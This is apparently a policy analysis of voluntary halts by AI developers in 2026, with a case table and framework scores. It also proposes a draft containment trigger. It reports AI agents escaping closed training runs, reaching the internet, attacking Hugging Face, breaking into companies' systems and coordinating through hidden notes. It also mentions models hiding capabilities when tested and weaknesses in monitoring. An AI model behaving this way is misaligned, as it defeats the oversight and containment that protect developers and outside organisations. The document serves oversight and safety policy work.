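A limit shared by every developer would still need a rule for when to stop. So far, the only evidence about such rules comes from companies that chose for themselves whether to stop.

| Case (2026) | Who decided | What set it off | Did a written clause require it? | What stopped | How long | What ended it | Could an outsider check? |
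|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model for long-running tasks | OpenAI | It posted private results online | No | Staff use of the model | Unclear | Better safeguards | No |
| Research model, July | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Not for the escape; disputed for the Critical rating | The test, then all work on the model | Open-ended | – | Only the agents' behaviour |
| RL pause, August | OpenAI | Probably the same attack | No | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Tighter controls | No |
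| Astra, August | OpenAI | Possible Critical hacking ability | Arguably | Astra work outside secure systems, and the largest RL run | Until 28 August for the run | OpenAI's own checks | No |
| Training run, September | OpenAI | An agent reached the internet | Probably for that run, not for the rest | Training, tests and tool use of the top models | About 6 days, or 11 from the escape | Repairs and red-teaming | No |
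| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Worse alignment results than Astra | No | Its release | Permanent | – | No |
| Outside hacking tests, July | Anthropic | Break-ins during misconfigured tests | No | Those tests | Unclear | Unclear | Its testing partners could |
| Riskier RL environments, August | Anthropic | Probably the same break-ins | No | Those environments | Several weeks | Unclear | No |
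| Next model's pretraining, November | Anthropic | A decision to raise its standards | No | Pretraining of one model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's judgement | Barely, through a share-sale filing |
| Break-ins during outside tests | Google, Meta | Models entered real companies' systems | No | Nothing announced | – | – | – |
| Muse launch | Meta | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | A launch | Unclear | Unclear | No |

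OpenAI's 30-minute rule was the only written rule that probably required a stop, and it covered just one training run out of everything the company later paused. In the other cases, work stopped because somebody in charge thought it should. That reflects well on the people in charge in 2026, but it is a poor guide to what they or their successors will do when they have more to lose by stopping.

After an escape, developers stopped tests, reinforcement learning and tool use, the work that depends most on containment. No incident prompted the one delay to pretraining. So the companies have acted on the narrow argument for halting, not the wide one.

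It is harder to say why some escapes led to a halt and others didn't. Anthropic, Google and Meta all had break-ins through connections that people had left open, but only Anthropic announced a halt, so the cause doesn't explain the difference. Publicity may explain it a little better. Anthropic stopped its outside tests two days after OpenAI's admission, and OpenAI announced its wider September halt on the day it disclosed other incidents, while Google's breaches stayed out of the news for four months. This is a guess based on very few cases, and one of them counts against it, because OpenAI withdrew its long-running model and disclosed the withdrawal only later.

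### How researchers have graded the frameworks

METR compares developers' frameworks without scoring them. The common elements it lists include conditions for halting deployment and for halting development, both of which apply if a worrying capability emerges before the developer has suitable safeguards. Neither set of conditions refers to an escape. METR last updated the comparison in December 2025, before Anthropic and Meta softened their commitments to stop.

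*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving less credit for "may" than for "will". Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision any developer had written on each criterion would score 54%.

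One criterion is whether a developer has a clear policy of putting development on hold when its controls fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, with only 50% each, and most others got 25% or less. Even 50% may be too high, since xAI got the same score as OpenAI, which promises to halt, while xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk is "material and unjustifiable".

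These scores measure whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good or whether the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also disclose that SaferAI, where they did the work, had helped G42, which came third among the twelve companies, with its framework.

The latest independent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the summer's disclosures and halts. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Anthropic also got the best grade for a safety framework, a B−, more than four months after it withdrew its promise to pause, so a framework can evidently get a good grade even if it imposes only a weak duty to stop.

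The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The institute campaigns for stronger limits on AI, and one of the index's reviewers founded Encode, whose general counsel has criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. But anyone can check the claim about pledges against the companies' documents, and it clearly holds for Anthropic and Meta.

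Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined whether the framework demands, requests, encourages or merely allows each action it covers. They found that it requests tests for a few kinds of risk but demands none, and that it allows the chief executive to reject the safety group's advice.

Their conclusion is right, but it follows almost automatically from their definitions. They define a demand as something nobody can work around, and no voluntary policy could meet that standard, however well drafted. They also don't examine the halt clause. Their finding about who can overrule whom is more useful, because even a perfectly precise trigger guarantees nothing if the chief executive can set it aside.

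### Whether the triggers are too vague

One way to test whether a trigger is too vague is to see if informed people, given the same facts, agree on whether an event has met it. OpenAI's Critical threshold does badly on this test, as the dispute over the July research model showed.

An escape is much easier to agree on. In September nobody disputed that the agent had reached the internet from a run that was supposed to be closed. Some cases are still unclear. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI had sometimes misread its alerts. When an agent didn't get the information it requested, reviewers took this as a sign that it hadn't got out, even though its requests had reached outside services. Defining an escape as any contact with an outside service, whether or not the agent gets what it requested, would remove that confusion.

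Much of the vagueness is in what developers promise to do once a trigger is met. OpenAI doesn't define "further development", Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" pausing, and nearly everyone uses the word "acceptable". The Future of Life Institute similarly complains that recent proposals for an industry-wide pause don't specify what would trigger the pause, what would lift it or who would judge. The charge of vagueness is therefore mostly correct about existing clauses, but that doesn't show that a clear one is impossible to write.

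People who prefer loose wording reply that precise thresholds go out of date, and they are right. Astra scored 100% on one of OpenAI's hacking tests, so a threshold based on that test could not distinguish Astra from a stronger model. But loose wording makes it impossible to check whether a threshold has been crossed. Google DeepMind once defined dangerous acceleration of AI research by comparison with 2020–2024 rates, giving a doubling as an example, and Stelling and colleagues found that the next version referred only to "historical rates". Developers also revise these documents often enough to keep precise thresholds current. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in less than five months and could have updated a numerical threshold in any of the revisions.

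Gaming is a more serious worry. A developer that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Escape triggers also have a loophole, because if a developer deliberately connects a model to the internet, nothing the model does there counts as an escape. A rule about escapes therefore has to specify which work must take place in a closed environment.

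The best argument for loose wording is that a precise list misses dangers nobody foresaw. Hardly anyone drafting a framework in 2025 would have thought to list a thousand agents organising themselves on a hidden message board. But vague frameworks do no better. Nine of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on processes for finding unknown risks. Reactor licences address the problem with a general duty to shut down when no listed action fits. A developer could do the same and keep full discretion to stop for reasons not on the list, because a trigger is weakened by discretion to carry on after a listed event, not by discretion to stop.

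### Four ways a trigger can fail

Even a clear trigger can have no effect. The event may go undetected, or the people who know about it may not declare that it meets the trigger. The developer may declare it but apply the required response narrowly, or may have rewritten the rule beforehand.

The July attack on Hugging Face was a failure of detection, since OpenAI took nine days to link the attack to its agents. Mediafax reports another case, in which an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian officials said the agent had not reached individuals' personal data. Anthropic's monitoring has weaknesses too. In March METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring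 system and found several new vulnerabilities.

On 27 June, staff traced the alert correctly but let the run continue, which was a failure to declare. The research model's missing Critical rating was another, unless OpenAI assessed the model privately and decided against that rating. The same failure occurred in September, when two and a half hours passed between a person acknowledging the alert and somebody stopping the run. After that, the September halt worked, and OpenAI eventually stopped far more than any rule required.

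OpenAI applied its trigger narrowly in the Astra case. It let Astra work continue wherever the security was good enough, and declared the model Critical only after restarting its largest run. That may have been sensible, but it was much less than the halt to "further development" that OpenAI's framework describes.

Rewriting a trigger is difficult to spot because a deleted trigger never fires. The clearest example may be Anthropic's reported statement to investors in November that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI development, though the evidence for that statement is thin. Under its old promise, Anthropic would probably have needed matching safeguards or a pause, whereas now its duty depends on its rivals. Meta has also softened its old "Stop", but no Meta model is known to have reached the level where the change would matter. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework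 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version that August left them out.

The remaining cases belong to none of the four. No rule covered OpenAI's long-running model, its two-week RL pause, GPT-6.1 Astra, or any of Anthropic's three halts, but the companies stopped anyway. Meta's reasons for delaying Muse are too unclear to classify. Google and Meta had no trigger for events like their models' break-ins, so they did not ignore one. Having no applicable trigger is the most common situation in the table, and better enforcement would not change it.

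Fixing one weakness also helps less than it might seem. As an illustration, if a trigger had an 80% chance of surviving each of the four dangers, independently of the others, it would work 41% of the time. Perfect detection would raise that to only 51%. Since July, OpenAI has mainly fixed problems with detection and fast shutdown, which does not address the rewriting or the narrow readings.

The companies can fairly reply that they did stop, and that they lost something by doing so. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their own voluntary pauses when they called for tighter rules. OpenAI has complained that its September pause set it back against competitors. A company indifferent to the danger would not have accepted these losses.

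But the developers gave up little by halting. thezvi's *AI #197* reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra in December, when it was already out, so shelving GPT-6.1 seems to have set OpenAI back a couple of months at most. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to California, but it has publicly connected halts with about three escapes. Many of the 80 may have been trivial, and staff may have paused small pieces of work without announcing it. Still, the voluntary halts show only that developers sometimes stop. They are weak evidence about what happens when a rule requires a developer to stop and its leaders would rather not.

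### A containment trigger in six parts

A trigger for containment failures could read as follows.

1. Event: a model exchanges data with any system, network or agent that is not on the run's written list of permitted contacts. Intent, cause and harm don't matter, and human error counts. If nobody wrote a list, any outside contact counts.
2. Standard of evidence: an alert or report that the staff on call cannot show to be false within 30 minutes.
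3. Scope: the run itself and every run that relies on the same faulty barrier. If the model got past a barrier by its own efforts, or carried on after recognising that its target was real, the developer also stops all work in which that model uses tools. After a second such escape within 90 days, it stops all tool use by models at least as capable.
4. Deadline: the run stops when the 30 minutes are up, and the wider work within 24 hours.
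5. Decider: the person on call orders the stop, and no manager can overrule it. Restarting the affected runs takes the approval of someone outside the team that runs them. Restarting anything wider takes the approval of an outside evaluator.
6. Restart condition: a written explanation of how the model got out, a repair, and an unsuccessful attack on the repair by models at least as capable as the one that escaped. The evaluator must answer within ten working days.

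The 30 minutes and the burden of proof come from OpenAI's August rule. Pretraining, which involves no tools, continues throughout.

False alarms would be the main everyday problem. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 jobs a week in which a model uses tools, 1 in 500 sets off an alert, and staff can disprove nine in ten alerts within the time limit. Two jobs a week would then stop without good reason. Researchers could tolerate that, but not two halts a week to all frontier work, so the wider halts should require evidence about how the model got out.

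Anyone drafting such a rule now knows how the 2026 incidents unfolded and can write the rule to fit them. Testing the rule against those incidents is therefore better for finding its faults than for showing that it works.

#### The July breach

The first contact in this incident came on 12 May, when agents that were supposed to be separate began leaving one another notes. Nobody is known to have noticed that day. The trigger would have fired around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, when an internal team saw some of the activity. If that team had said nothing, the 27 June alert would still have set off the trigger two weeks before the attack, because staff investigated and confirmed that the alert was real.

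OpenAI would then have stopped the affected run, all tool use by the research model, and every run that drew software from the same internal service. This could have halted a large part of the company's research. In May, that would have looked absurd because people had only seen some agents leave notes and reach the internet. The staff on call would have been under great pressure to conclude that the alert was false.

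The restart condition would probably have done more good than the stop. In July, agents got past the rebuilt service within about a day of the tests resuming. If the same models had been told to attack the service before the tests resumed, they would very likely have found the flaw.

If nobody had reported anything in May or June, the rule would have been useless. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the July tests, so no alert would have started the 30 minutes until its own network came under attack on 19 July.

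#### The September escape

In September the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, so the rule would have stopped the run no more than 45 minutes after the escape. OpenAI took about two hours and 50 minutes to stop it. The agent might still have sent some or all of its questions, but it would have been clear to everyone that the run had to stop.

This was also the second escape within 90 days in which a model had found its own way out, so the wider halt would have begun by 21 September, four days before OpenAI announced one. OpenAI was ready to restart on 1 October. If an evaluator had taken the full ten working days to answer, the wider halt would have lasted until 15 October, or about 24 days instead of about six.

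That looks excessive for an incident in which an agent put questions to a public chatbot. In its defence, two escapes in one summer are better evidence about the developer's barriers than either is alone, and OpenAI's red team did find several more ways out. But it found them within days. The extra two weeks would have added only an outsider's confirmation, and OpenAI's repair was already fairly thorough. According to Business Standard, the company added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the September access. Limiting the evaluator to three working days would have kept most of the benefit with much less delay.

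#### Gemini's misconfigured test

When Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, it would have met the trigger immediately, because a real company would almost certainly not have been on the list of permitted contacts. But Google seems to have learned of the problem only when Irregular told its clients in late July, so any halt would have come about two months late, after the tests it was meant to stop.

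At that point Google would have paused any tests that used the same set-up, probably for a few days. The wider halt would not have applied, because Gemini had not defeated a barrier and reportedly stopped once it recognised the companies as real. If Meta's model knew that the company it broke into was real, Meta would have had to stop all tool use by that model. The draft therefore gives Meta an incentive to conclude that the model didn't know.

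The list of permitted contacts would also have been hard to get right, because some hacking tests allow limited internet access and a tester can't name every harmless website in advance. A strict list would stop many of these tests for trivial reasons, but a list that permitted "the internet" would have allowed Gemini's break-ins. Testers could instead permit reading public pages and forbid logging in anywhere, which would have caught all three break-ins.

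A larger gap is that the draft does not require a developer to notify other developers, as coordinated pausing does. Without that duty, a halt at Anthropic in April would not have stopped Google's test in May.
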